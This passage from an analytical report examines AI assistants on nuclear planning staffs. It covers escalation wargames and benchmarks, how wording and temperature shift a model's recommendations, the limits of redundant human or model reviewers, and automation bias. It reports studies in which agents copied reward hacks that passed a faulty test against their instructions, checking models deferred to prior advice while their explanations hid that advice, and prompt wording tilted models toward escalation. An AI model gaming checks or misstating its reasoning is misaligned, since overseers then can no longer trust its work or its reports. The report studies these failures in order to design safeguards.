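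Payne replies that the same rules and profiles produced very different behaviour. For example, when GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that the models differ and that the rules did not make escalation inevitable. But no version of the game rewarded concessions, so it is unclear how much of the 95 percent came from the models rather than the rules.

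The 95 percent figure may also overstate deliberate nuclear use. Payne's category covers every action at or above a limited nuclear strike on the ladder, but two of the higher rungs are only threats, so a game in which a model threatened cities without firing anything could count as nuclear use. Accidents, which affected 86 percent of the games, could also move a lesser threat into this category.

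Panda and Reddie (2026), two wargame specialists, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such experiments provide evidence about language models but not about how people would behave in a crisis. They suspect that the models escalate partly because of what they learned in training. Books on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials' private doubts seldom reach the public record. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing the training texts.

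Leo Keay got less alarming results by giving a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames with human players. His article *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, reports that nuclear use in hundreds of simulations was usually limited, and came when a country was about to lose a regional war. The article gives no rates to compare with Payne's, but it suggests that the information a staff connects to its assistant could matter as much as the model it buys.

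### A benchmark with five options

The largest study so far, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used short questions instead of games. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied the country the model advised and sometimes added a sentence about a threat to that country's survival and another about a nuclear strike. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

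In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear force ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Zhipu's GLM. These were mostly threats. Nuclear force made up less than 2 percent of each model's answers, and Claude never recommended it.

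With one option for restraint and four for escalation, a model choosing at random would pick a nuclear option 40 percent of the time. All eight models did so much less often, but random choice is a poor standard for judgment. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to the same questions, so their results cannot show whether the models were more or less aggressive than a military staff.

The fixed menu also left out options that a staff might well propose, such as consulting allies, sending a private message or waiting for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 14 of 24 arms control answers. In all 14 arms control cases, they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Most of the new proposals combined or qualified listed options, so the menu recorded the general direction of a model's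 answer fairly well but removed the conditions that can make a plan safer.

Answers also varied when only the order of the options changed. All five runs produced the same answer on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Google's Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

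This variation matters if several commands ask the same question. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 10 percent of its answers to a particular prompt. If three commands each ask once, the chance that at least one gets that recommendation is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. The officers who receive it may think something in their reports prompted it, when the other commands could have got the same recommendation by asking again.

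The country a model advised affected its answers more than the added sentences did. Models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and about 10 percent when they advised the United States. The added sentences raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may be realistic, since their nuclear doctrines differ. But a staff that used one assistant both to write American options and to play the adversary could get mild advice for its own side and a very threatening opponent.

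The Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) has a project on the same subject as the paper and with almost the same name, the *Nuclear Decisionmaking Benchmark*. Three of the paper's authors, including Benjamin Jensen, work at CSIS. The others work at Scale AI, which also collaborated with the lab on the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*. The nuclear benchmark is almost certainly the public presentation of the work in the paper, so the two count as one piece of evidence. Scale AI is the lead contractor for the Pentagon's Thunderforge project and has a commercial interest in how people judge AI planning tools. The paper nevertheless opposes using language models to make nuclear decisions, and its authors released their prompts and answers for others to check.

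### How much depends on the wording?

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single move in a board game. Each model advised a country that could destroy its opponent without risk of retaliation, and launching always won. Touchent varied the language of the prompt and ran each version 30 times per model. In the scenario where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of English runs and no Japanese runs. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs in every language.

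In a follow-up test, Touchent told Claude Sonnet to write all its analysis in English, and launches rose from 40 to 93 percent, although the prompt was already in English. When he told it to analyse the same prompt in Japanese, the rate was 37 percent. Touchent suggests that Japanese text may carry stronger associations with the victims of nuclear weapons, but he did not examine the training data in this experiment. An officer who asks an assistant to "show your full analysis" probably doesn't know that such an apparently harmless request could change the recommendation.

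GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, and its results differ enormously:

| Test | Task | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, open-ended games | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, games with a deadline | Lead a country for 12 to 20 turns | Reached it in 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent, in English | Advise on one move when launching always wins | Recommended a launch in 90 of 90 runs |
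| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options | Chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of escalation answers |

The measures differ, since a model has more chances to cross an escalation threshold in a long game than when answering a single question. Even so, calling GPT-5.2 hawkish or restrained in general would be wrong for at least one of these tests. To learn how an assistant will behave, a command has to test it with the documents, instructions and tasks that its own staff would use.

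### What reduced escalation?

Wording can also reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran one of Rivera and colleagues' scenarios, the one that begins without a conflict, on a small model called Mistral-7B. They changed either the prompt or a setting called temperature, and ran each version ten times.

Temperature controls how much chance there is in a model's choice of words. If the model gives a possible next word the probability p, a temperature of T changes it to:

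New probability = p^(1/T) ÷ the sum of p^(1/T) over all possible words

A simplified example, which treats each of three whole decisions as a single word, shows the effect. If a model at a temperature of 1 has a 60 percent chance of waiting, a 35 percent chance of using conventional force and a 5 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon, then at 0.5 the chances become about 74, 25 and 0.5 percent. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely choice more likely and nearly eliminates rare ones. It would also make a model that usually preferred force choose it more often, so it would not reduce escalation in every model.

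The prompt changes were short. One added a fifty-word summary of research on escalation. Another told the model to write down, before acting, how it would balance its goals against the risk of an unwanted response. A third told it to write down strategies for de-escalation. The results were:

| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
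| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38 percent |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48 percent |
| Summary of research | Not given | 8 percent |
| Write down how to balance goals and risks | 4.61 | 28 percent |
| Write down strategies for de-escalation | 2.76 | 57 percent |

With the de-escalation prompt, violent actions fell by more than 80 percent and nuclear actions disappeared. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their experiment does show that a user without technical training can reduce escalation considerably, and that asking the model to think in a particular way works better than giving it a short reading.

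Their broader conclusion goes further than the evidence. They chose a small model with little safety training as a hard test, but its original score of 6.37 was below GPT-4's 9.8 and far below GPT-3.5's 20.9 in the earlier study. The scores are not strictly comparable, but this model may have been easier to restrain than expected. A model can also lower its score by giving way on everything, which a commander would not consider good advice, and the study did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals.

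If fifty words can make a model more cautious, a similar number can probably make it more aggressive. Whoever writes an assistant's standing instructions would control that wording, so a service that wants a larger role for its bombers could tilt the plans that way without altering any data.

### From playing a leader to drafting for one

In most of these experiments, a model picked one or more actions from a fixed list, whereas an assistant on a staff would write several options for someone else to choose from. A model that would choose restraint may still write a detailed strike plan if an officer asks for three military options, and one that tends to choose force may list a diplomatic option when asked for a full range. The rate at which a model launches missiles in a game is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would bias the options it drafts toward escalation.

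The George Mason game comes closest to the staff task because GPT-4 produced a broad list of recommendations each turn. These included evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a campaign to win public support, none of which the human team had considered. The players said afterwards that they would often have adopted such suggestions from a staff member or an AI assistant. However, GPT-4 did not answer some direct questions.

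Posen and Snyder's reasoning applies only partly to software, because a model has no budget to defend or career to advance. But it could reproduce the preferences of the officers and strategists whose writing it was trained on, as Panda and Reddie suspect. It might also repeat the habit of describing a plan for action in detail while barely describing the option to wait. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

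### How three options can steer a decision

Human staffs have long influenced leaders by choosing which options to present. Henry Kissinger joked in his memoirs that the classic options paper offered nuclear war, present policy or surrender. Staffs include the extreme options to make the middle one look sensible, but a leader may choose an extreme one. The New York Times reported in January 2020 that Pentagon officials had offered President Trump the option of killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani without expecting him to choose it, but he did.

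In the earlier example, a rival state moved its missile launchers overnight, and the staff's three options were to hold and watch, to disperse some bombers, or to send a submarine to sea. An assistant might instead propose dispersing some bombers, dispersing them and sending the submarine, or doing both and announcing a higher state of alert. Each option is defensible by itself, but the list omits holding and watching, even though no one argued against it. Dispersing the bombers is now the most cautious choice, and a commander who prefers the middle option will also send the submarine.

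Wording can have a similar effect even when the draft includes every option. "Take no action" sounds negligent compared with "Keep the present posture until the next satellite pass at 22:00, then decide." Both leave the forces as they are, but the second gives the commander a reason to wait and a time to reconsider. The order of the options may also matter if a ten-minute briefing spends six minutes on the first one.

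Small effects like these could add up. Suppose a commander would choose a riskier option in 20 percent of such crises, which is odds of 1 to 4. Now suppose that the assistant's selection of options, their order, their wording and its recommendation each raise those odds by a fifth:

New odds = 1/4 × 1.2⁴ ≈ 0.52

That is a probability of about 34 percent. The figures are invented, and the effects might overlap or commanders might discount them. But none of the four changes would look like a serious bias to an officer reviewing the paper. One model could also bias every command that used it in the same direction, whereas officers differ from one another and change jobs.

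### Putting delay and de-escalation on the list

The same influence could help a staff that leans too far towards force. An officer could ask the assistant for the best case for waiting twelve hours, or for a step that the adversary could see and commanders could easily reverse. In the example, the assistant might propose keeping the bombers where they are, asking the rival government about the launchers through an existing hotline, and preparing the dispersal order without sending it. It could add that the staff will reconsider if the missing support vehicles appear or the rival refuses to answer.

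A rule that every paper must include such an option would not require AI. But tired planners can satisfy the rule with one weak sentence, while an assistant could give the option the same detail as the others in a few minutes. The experiments offer some reason to expect useful drafts. Models added conditions and fallback steps when Jensen and colleagues did not limit them to a menu of choices, and Elbaum and Panter's most effective prompt asked directly for ways to de-escalate. Panda and Reddie warn that strategists have written relatively little about how to end a nuclear crisis or accept a limited defeat, so the drafts may be thinner on these subjects.

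An instruction to de-escalate in every case would create a different bias. Sometimes bombers are in danger on the ground, and delay would leave the president with fewer forces. The assistant should therefore state the disadvantages of waiting and when the option would expire, just as it should state how the adversary might interpret a dispersal. Officers who already favour dispersal may still delete the alternative before the briefing, or weaken it so that the commander rejects it. A commander who wants a real choice could ask a different officer to present the case for waiting.

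## Can a human reviewer or a second model catch the assistant's errors?

A staff could have a human reviewer, a second language model or both check everything an assistant writes, much as a commander might ask a different officer to argue for waiting. High-reliability theorists put a lot of trust in this kind of redundancy. How much it helps depends on whether the second checker would miss the same errors as the assistant.

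### Why adding a checker can disappoint

Suppose one reviewer misses 10 percent of the errors in a draft and a second reviewer also misses 10 percent. If their misses are unrelated, only 1 percent of the errors get past both. Now suppose that 30 percent of each reviewer's misses come from a shared cause, such as a wrong entry in a database that both consult. That cause defeats both of them on 3 percent of the errors. Each also misses another 7 percent for separate reasons, so the share that gets past both is about:

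0.03 + 0.07² = 0.035

That is 3.5 percent, and more reviewers with the same weakness would hardly reduce it:

| Reviewers | Errors missed if misses are unrelated | Errors missed if 30 percent of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 2 | 1 percent | 3.5 percent |
| 3 | 0.1 percent | 3.03 percent |
| 4 | 0.01 percent | 3.002 percent |

Halving the shared cause of missed errors would reduce the share that two reviewers both miss to about 2 percent, a bigger improvement than adding a third and fourth reviewer.

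Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that redundancy can even make a system less safe. He was writing about the rush to put more guards on American nuclear sites after September 2001, but his reasons apply to reviewers too. One is common-mode failure, which an extra component can cause as well as suffer. In a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, he imagines a jet on which 40 percent of engine failures destroy the other engines too, for example by starting a fire. Suppose each engine fails on 10 percent of flights, an absurdly high figure that makes the effect easy to see. With n engines, the chance of losing them all is:

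1 − (1 − 0.04)ⁿ + 0.06ⁿ

This gives 10 percent for one engine, 8.2 percent for two and 11.5 percent for three, so a jet with three engines is more dangerous than a jet with one. A second model that rewrites the draft carries a similar risk, because it can add a mistake after the last human has read the text. Limiting the second model to commenting on the draft removes this risk.

People may also relax because they know someone else is checking, which Sagan calls social shirking. Engineers can ignore this when they add a backup pump, since a pump works the same way whether or not it has a backup. Two reviewers who each became careless enough to miss 35 percent of errors would together miss about 12 percent, doing worse than one careful reviewer.

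Finally, people may run a system harder because it feels safer. Sagan argues that this helps explain the Challenger launch. Four senior managers at Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, stopped supporting a delay when a NASA official reminded them of the backup seal. In Vaughan's account, the managers were following the rules, but Sagan objects that this does not explain why nobody asked for more time that night. Both accounts could be true, since faith in a backup could be one reason the rules seemed adequate. On a planning staff, a second model might cut the share of errors that are missed from 10 to 3.5 percent. If the commander then asked for four times as many option papers, 40 percent more errors would reach the briefing.

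Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that such conclusions depend heavily on the numbers assumed. In Sagan's example of shirking, one guard is 75 percent effective and each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective, so the force becomes useless at six guards. Bunn showed that if each additional guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.95, protection quickly approaches 100 percent and stays there. More people can also allow new protections, such as a rule that nobody handles a weapon alone. No public data showed which curve was right. Bunn proposed collecting data from exercises, although guards who know they are in a test are less likely to shirk. A later simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode failure, but it also used no measurements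 of real guards.

### Four checks at Minot

In August 2007, a series of human checks failed in the US nuclear forces, and a bomber flew six nuclear-armed missiles across the country without anyone noticing. The Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. Crews at Minot were supposed to replace the nuclear warheads with inert payloads before the missiles left. Each B-52 flight carried twelve missiles, six on a pylon under each wing.

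According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), munitions staff replaced one of the two scheduled pylons with another whose parts were closer to their expiry dates. They changed the movement plan but not the documents that crews used for their daily work, so the crews collected the original pylon, whose missiles still had their warheads. *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (Spencer, Ludin and Nelson, 2012) adds that the airmen had relied on a PowerPoint slide from one inexperienced colleague instead of their squadron's published maintenance schedule.

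Armed and inert missiles look the same from outside, so a crew has to look through a small window in each one to tell them apart. Minot kept both kinds in the same building. Staff had once marked inert pylons with placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones, but by 2007 they used a single sheet of paper.

Four groups should have discovered the mistake before take-off:

| Group | Required check | What happened |
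|---|---|---|
| Crew opening the storage building | Verify every missile before doing anything else, which takes about 45 minutes | Helped hitch up the trailer during the check and missed the warheads |
| Convoy crew | Verify the payloads before towing | Did not inspect them |
| Aircraft crew chief | Verify the payloads before accepting them | Accepted them without checking |
| Aircrew | Verify every missile on both pylons | The radar navigator looked at only one pylon, which held inert missiles |

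Minot's control centre also failed to look up the pylons in a database, according to DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*. The B-52 flew to Barksdale on 30 August (Spencer and colleagues give the 31st) and stood there unguarded for nine hours. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, the ground crew came only to unload the missiles as scheduled. They found the warheads when they looked through the windows, as their checklist required.

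The four groups at Minot all thought the missiles were inert, and each of the later groups could assume that an earlier one had looked, so their checks were not independent. If each group had independently missed one wrong pylon in ten, all four would have missed the same one only once in 10,000 times. When the Defense Science Board questioned other crews, some had not understood "verify" to mean a physical check. The rules had also become unclear. The Board found that the same checklist applied whatever a missile contained, while Spencer and colleagues write that the crew chief had no duty to check missiles on a flight that everyone expected to be non-nuclear. The Air Force had also stopped requiring crews to record serial numbers and sign for bomber weapons at each handover, though it still required this for the warheads of land-based missiles.

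The Barksdale crew had the same reason to expect inert missiles, but they looked at the missiles instead of relying on the paperwork. A reviewer can make the same kind of check by comparing an assistant's summary with the original satellite image rather than with another summary.

At Minot, the movement plan and the work documents listed different pylons, so an assistant that compared them might have found the mismatch before anyone opened the building. But if one model had written the work order from the old schedule and a second had checked it against the same schedule, the check would have found no mismatch.

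Spencer and colleagues also describe a mistake that began in 2005, when a warehouse in Utah received nose-cone parts for nuclear missiles in a container that nobody opened. When workers scanned the barcode, the software produced no stock number, so they chose one themselves, and it was the number for a helicopter battery. The warehouse later shipped the parts to Taiwan, which had ordered batteries. Taiwan reported the error in January 2007, but the US government took fourteen months to acknowledge it.

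### How readily do people defer to a machine?

The crews at Minot trusted paperwork and one another. Officers who review an assistant's work may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt.

In the largest experiment on this in a security setting, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were ordinary citizens doing a quick visual task, so the size of the effect probably does not carry over to officers reading a plan. The pattern may be more useful, because it suggests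 that a staff could be most at risk some weeks after getting an assistant, when officers no longer distrust it but have not yet learned how it fails. However, the study compared people with different levels of experience and did not follow the same people as they gained it.

In a smaller experiment that came much closer to nuclear decisions, 113 people faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis had 25 warning indicators, and participants had under two minutes to estimate the risk of attack and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI system. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the supposed AI assessment put the chance of a launch at 67 percent and recommended a strike.

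| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8 percent |
| AI adviser that had been reliable in all four earlier crises | 31.4 percent |
| AI adviser that had made one obvious mistake earlier | 9.1 percent |

The percentages correspond to 3 of 34 people, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44, so the result would have changed noticeably if a few people had chosen differently. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and no group received the same advice from a human, who might have been just as persuasive. The experiment is useful evidence that a short run of good results can make people discount what they can see for themselves, but weak evidence about how often a trained officer would do so.

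Exposure to a failure seemed to fix the problem, but people may simply have stopped listening to the AI system, which would have worked well in the fifth crisis because the system was wrong. Testing whether they had learned to judge its advice would require another crisis in which the system correctly warned of something the indicators did not make obvious.

The most relevant evidence about officers is in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. The military group had better calibrated views of AI and was less prone to automation bias. The study concludes that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce the risk. The difference between the groups is a good reason not to apply results from the public directly to a nuclear staff. But West Point trains future officers, few of whom have spent years approving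 drafts under a deadline, and the experiment tested individuals. The study recommends experiments with teams and notes that some risks come from decisions at the top of a military organisation. For example, if a commander allows ten minutes to review a forty-page plan, the reviewers will miss errors even if they have no bias.

Researchers disagree about whether long experience with AI will make people better at catching its errors. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people learn more about AI. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), which examines the review of nuclear power plants, warns that reviewers who routinely see an AI system's output before forming their own judgment may gradually change how they review, without noticing. They may also assume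 that a paragraph is sound because the software has not flagged it. Plant review resembles staff work more than a two-minute crisis does, because it involves slow reading of long documents.

Much of this disagreement is about feedback. Participants in the North Korea experiment learned the outcome after every crisis, but a planner who approves a paragraph about how an adversary would react to a bomber dispersal may never find out whether it was right. Years of such work would therefore make planners familiar with the assistant without teaching them when to doubt it.

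### When people reject good advice

People can also trust machines too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between their own forecasts and those of a statistical model. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including some mistakes, were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it do better than a human. An officer who catches an assistant in one silly error may therefore ignore its next warning, even if it is correct.

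In a warning centre, dismissing a real warning could be as dangerous as trusting a false alarm. On 7 December 1941, radar operators in Hawaii reported a large formation of aircraft approaching. The officer who took the call was expecting American bombers from California and told them not to worry. The aircraft were the first wave of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

A checking tool can cause this kind of distrust by flagging too many statements. Suppose a plan contains 500 statements, of which 10 are wrong. A second model catches 9 of the 10 but also flags 5 percent of the correct ones, or about 25. Only about one flag in four is justified. An officer who has just dismissed six in a row may dismiss the seventh without reading it.

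### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A second model from another company may not provide an independent check, because separate teams can find the same parts of a problem difficult. In the 1980s, researchers tested whether separately written versions of ordinary software fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran a million tests on them. Each version was extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their faults had been unrelated.

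Language models have even more in common, since companies train them on much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, whereas random guesses among three wrong answers would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found the same trend. They also found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

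The 60 percent figure covers only the cases in which both models were wrong. The second model may well be right when the first is wrong, so a staff can't use the figure to estimate how many errors a second model would miss. But it does show that agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it seems. Companies have since replaced most of those models, and multiple-choice questions differ from staff papers. In Lee and colleagues' tests with company filings, which are closer to staff work, using a second model helped only slightly more than a good prompt did.

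The second model may also defer to the first. The North Korea experiment included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as participants and ran each ten times per condition. Without advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from the previously reliable AI system, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5's explanation omitted the advice and described the indicators themselves as dangerous. Both models are old, but a staff could easily repeat the test with current ones. If advice influences a checking model in this way, an officer who reads its explanation will think it assessed the evidence independently.

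### When agents learn from each other's work

A staff might also run a team of AI agents in which some write options and others check them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how agents in such teams influence one another, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests was faulty and failed correct code. The agent could report the fault, submit correct code anyway, or cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

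OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 percent of the time when it worked alone. In a team with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer. It judged individual pieces of work very well, approving only 1 of 172 cheats. But the cheats stayed in the shared record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. Even a rejected cheat showed agents how to pass the faulty test.

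Warnings limited the spread of cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so when an honest agent posted a warning, and only 2 after two warnings. A warning helped much less once the system had accepted a cheat. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the task, because in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

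Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with a built-in trap, and cheating is different from misreading a report. But a staff could create a similar trap by accident. For example, its software might reject any option paper that doesn't give two sources for each claim, and an agent could get its paper accepted by citing the same embassy cable under two titles. If other agents can see that paper, they may copy the trick, and the commander would then receive several papers that appear well sourced but all depend on one cable. Nobody has tested whether planning agents would do this, but Vaid's results are a good reason not to count agents with a shared record as independent checks.

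### Epistemic capture

In September 2026, Shanahan told an audience in Washington that advanced models increase the familiar risk of automation bias and introduce a more insidious one, "epistemic capture". Given Shanahan's wider worry about what commanders come to believe, the term fits a staff that depends on AI for its whole picture of a situation, including the evidence it would use to check that picture.

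In the North Korea experiment, participants had all 25 indicators in front of them, so anyone who followed the AI system's advice against those indicators was showing automation bias. If the system had first chosen those 25 from several thousand and left out the reassuring ones, a careful participant who compared the advice with the indicators would have found that they matched. Telling that participant to be more sceptical would not have helped, because the contrary evidence was missing.

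Epistemic capture could also develop slowly. If officers learn about a rival's army mainly from AI summaries, those summaries will shape what they consider normal, and they will judge later summaries by that standard. An officer might distrust the assistant's recommendations but still accept its account of what happened. Shanahan warned in 2025 that leaders may not realise any of this has happened.

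Nobody has measured epistemic capture. A staff can become trapped in its own assumptions without any software, but a shared model could trap several offices in the same assumptions.

### When a second checker helps

A second checker is most useful when it has different evidence from the assistant. Two modest checks against separate evidence may catch more errors than two excellent reviewers who read only the same draft. Satellite data in 1979 and the crew at Barksdale helped correct mistakes because neither depended on the record that contained the mistake. For a staff paper, the reviewer could be an analyst who has read the original cables, or a program that recalculates the number of available aircraft from the maintenance database.

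A reviewer who writes down a judgment before opening the assistant's draft also has something to compare the draft with. This takes longer, so a staff could reserve it for the few claims on which an option depends, such as whether the rival's launchers carry warheads.

Each reviewer also needs a separate task. If one officer is responsible for the sources and another for the arithmetic, neither can assume the other has checked both. Models could take on some of the tedious comparisons, such as matching every figure in a paper with its annex, since they are good at them. A human could then concentrate on whether the adversary would behave as the paper assumes. Reviewers need the authority to stop the paper, just as even the lowest-ranking sailor can stop a landing on an aircraft carrier. Petrov's disbelief would have been much less useful if he could only have commented on someone else's report.

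Spot checks work better for common errors than for rare ones. An officer who checks 20 of a plan's 200 statements at random has about a two in three chance of finding at least one error if 10 statements are wrong, but only a one in ten chance if a single statement is wrong. At Minot, the navigator checked one of two pylons, and the error was on the other. A staff can therefore use random checks to estimate how reliable its assistant usually is, but someone still has to check every claim that could by itself lead a commander to the wrong option.

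## Which safeguards are proposed, and how could they be tested?

No published law or international statement on AI and nuclear weapons requires a staff to check an assistant's claims in this way. Existing rules mostly cover the decision to use the weapons. Proposals that would cover summaries, options and planning tools come mainly from former officials and research groups. Nobody has published a test of any of these proposals in a nuclear staff.

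### What present rules cover

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the US defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. An AI assistant could draft every option the president sees without breaching the leaders' statement or the act.

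The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution adopted on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, is broader. It demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. A more general resolution on military AI drew more support in committee that autumn, with 166 votes to 5, although the United States and Russia opposed that one too, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia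 Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

A few national statements come closer to covering staff work. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Trump administration made a similar promise in May 2026 in its report to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference.

| Text | What it covers | Effect on an assistant's drafts |
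|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| US defence authorization act, fiscal year 2025 | Carrying out the president's decisions | None |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Command, control and communications systems as a whole | Possible, but the resolution is not binding |
| US report to the treaty conference, 2026 | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions | Probable, but nobody has defined it |

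Planning staffs inform decisions, so the word "informing" ought to cover AI planning assistants. But the Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human "in the loop" describes a person who selects a weapon's targets and authorises the attack. No equivalent definition exists for reviewing a drafted paragraph, so an officer who glances at a draft and clicks "approve" could claim to be in the loop. According to the Arms Control Association, as of July 2026 the major nuclear powers had no agreed guidelines for AI tools in nuclear operations and were not discussing how to put the principle of keeping a human in the loop into practice.

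Agreement on definitions will be hard to reach. Russia objects to terms such as "meaningful human control" and "traceability" in international agreements because international law does not define them. Shanahan notes that an early draft of a US-sponsored declaration on military AI included the promise about informing decisions, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, urged Trump and Xi to open talks on the subject at their Washington summit that September. Two months later Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote that governments had not yet formally renounced even an algorithm that launches weapons by itself.

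In February 2025, the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, held a workshop on AI in nuclear command, control, and communications. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), found no agreed US guidance or metrics for judging where AI should be used in these systems. Participants rated planning among the riskier uses.

### Labels and source records

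Shanahan proposes that staffs disclose any generative AI used in developing a nuclear course of action. This would help the planner in Nebraska only if the disclosure began at the regional command, where the analyst used the chatbot, and remained through every rewrite. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) adds that leaders must be able to challenge an AI-generated assessment's assumptions and confidence levels, and must have the authority and time to disregard it.

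A label that says only whether a language model was used would soon become useless. The US military already uses language models routinely, so nearly every assessment may soon involve one, and readers ignore a warning that appears on every page. Officers might also treat unlabelled text as safe, even though some authors will forget to disclose that they used a model and others will prefer not to. A more useful label would record what the model did. A commander could reasonably ignore a note that a model had translated a cable, but ask who had checked an option that a model had proposed.

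Staffs would still need source records, because disclosure would not reveal that three reports came from the same railway worker. Writing records for sixty reports at two minutes each would take two hours, and staff rushing to give the commander options by late afternoon will guess. A wrong entry does more harm than a blank one because it can make one witness look like two and make the mistake look official. A command could reduce this work by requiring full records only for the few claims an option depends on.

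### Preserving dissent and separating data

Staffs could protect doubts with a similar rule. When an analyst marks a sentence as a doubt, the assistant and later editors could reply to it but not delete it, and it would appear in the commander's paper in the analyst's own words. This would stop caveats from gradually disappearing as they pass between layers. However, officers who fear blame might mark everything to protect themselves. If thirty people each mark two doubts, the commander may not read any of the sixty.

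Limiting each person to one doubt per paper would force analysts to choose their most important one. The commander would also need to know whom to call about it, but putting a name on an objection exposes the junior officer who made it. Staffs could let analysts decide whether to give their names, although anonymous doubts would be harder to follow up.

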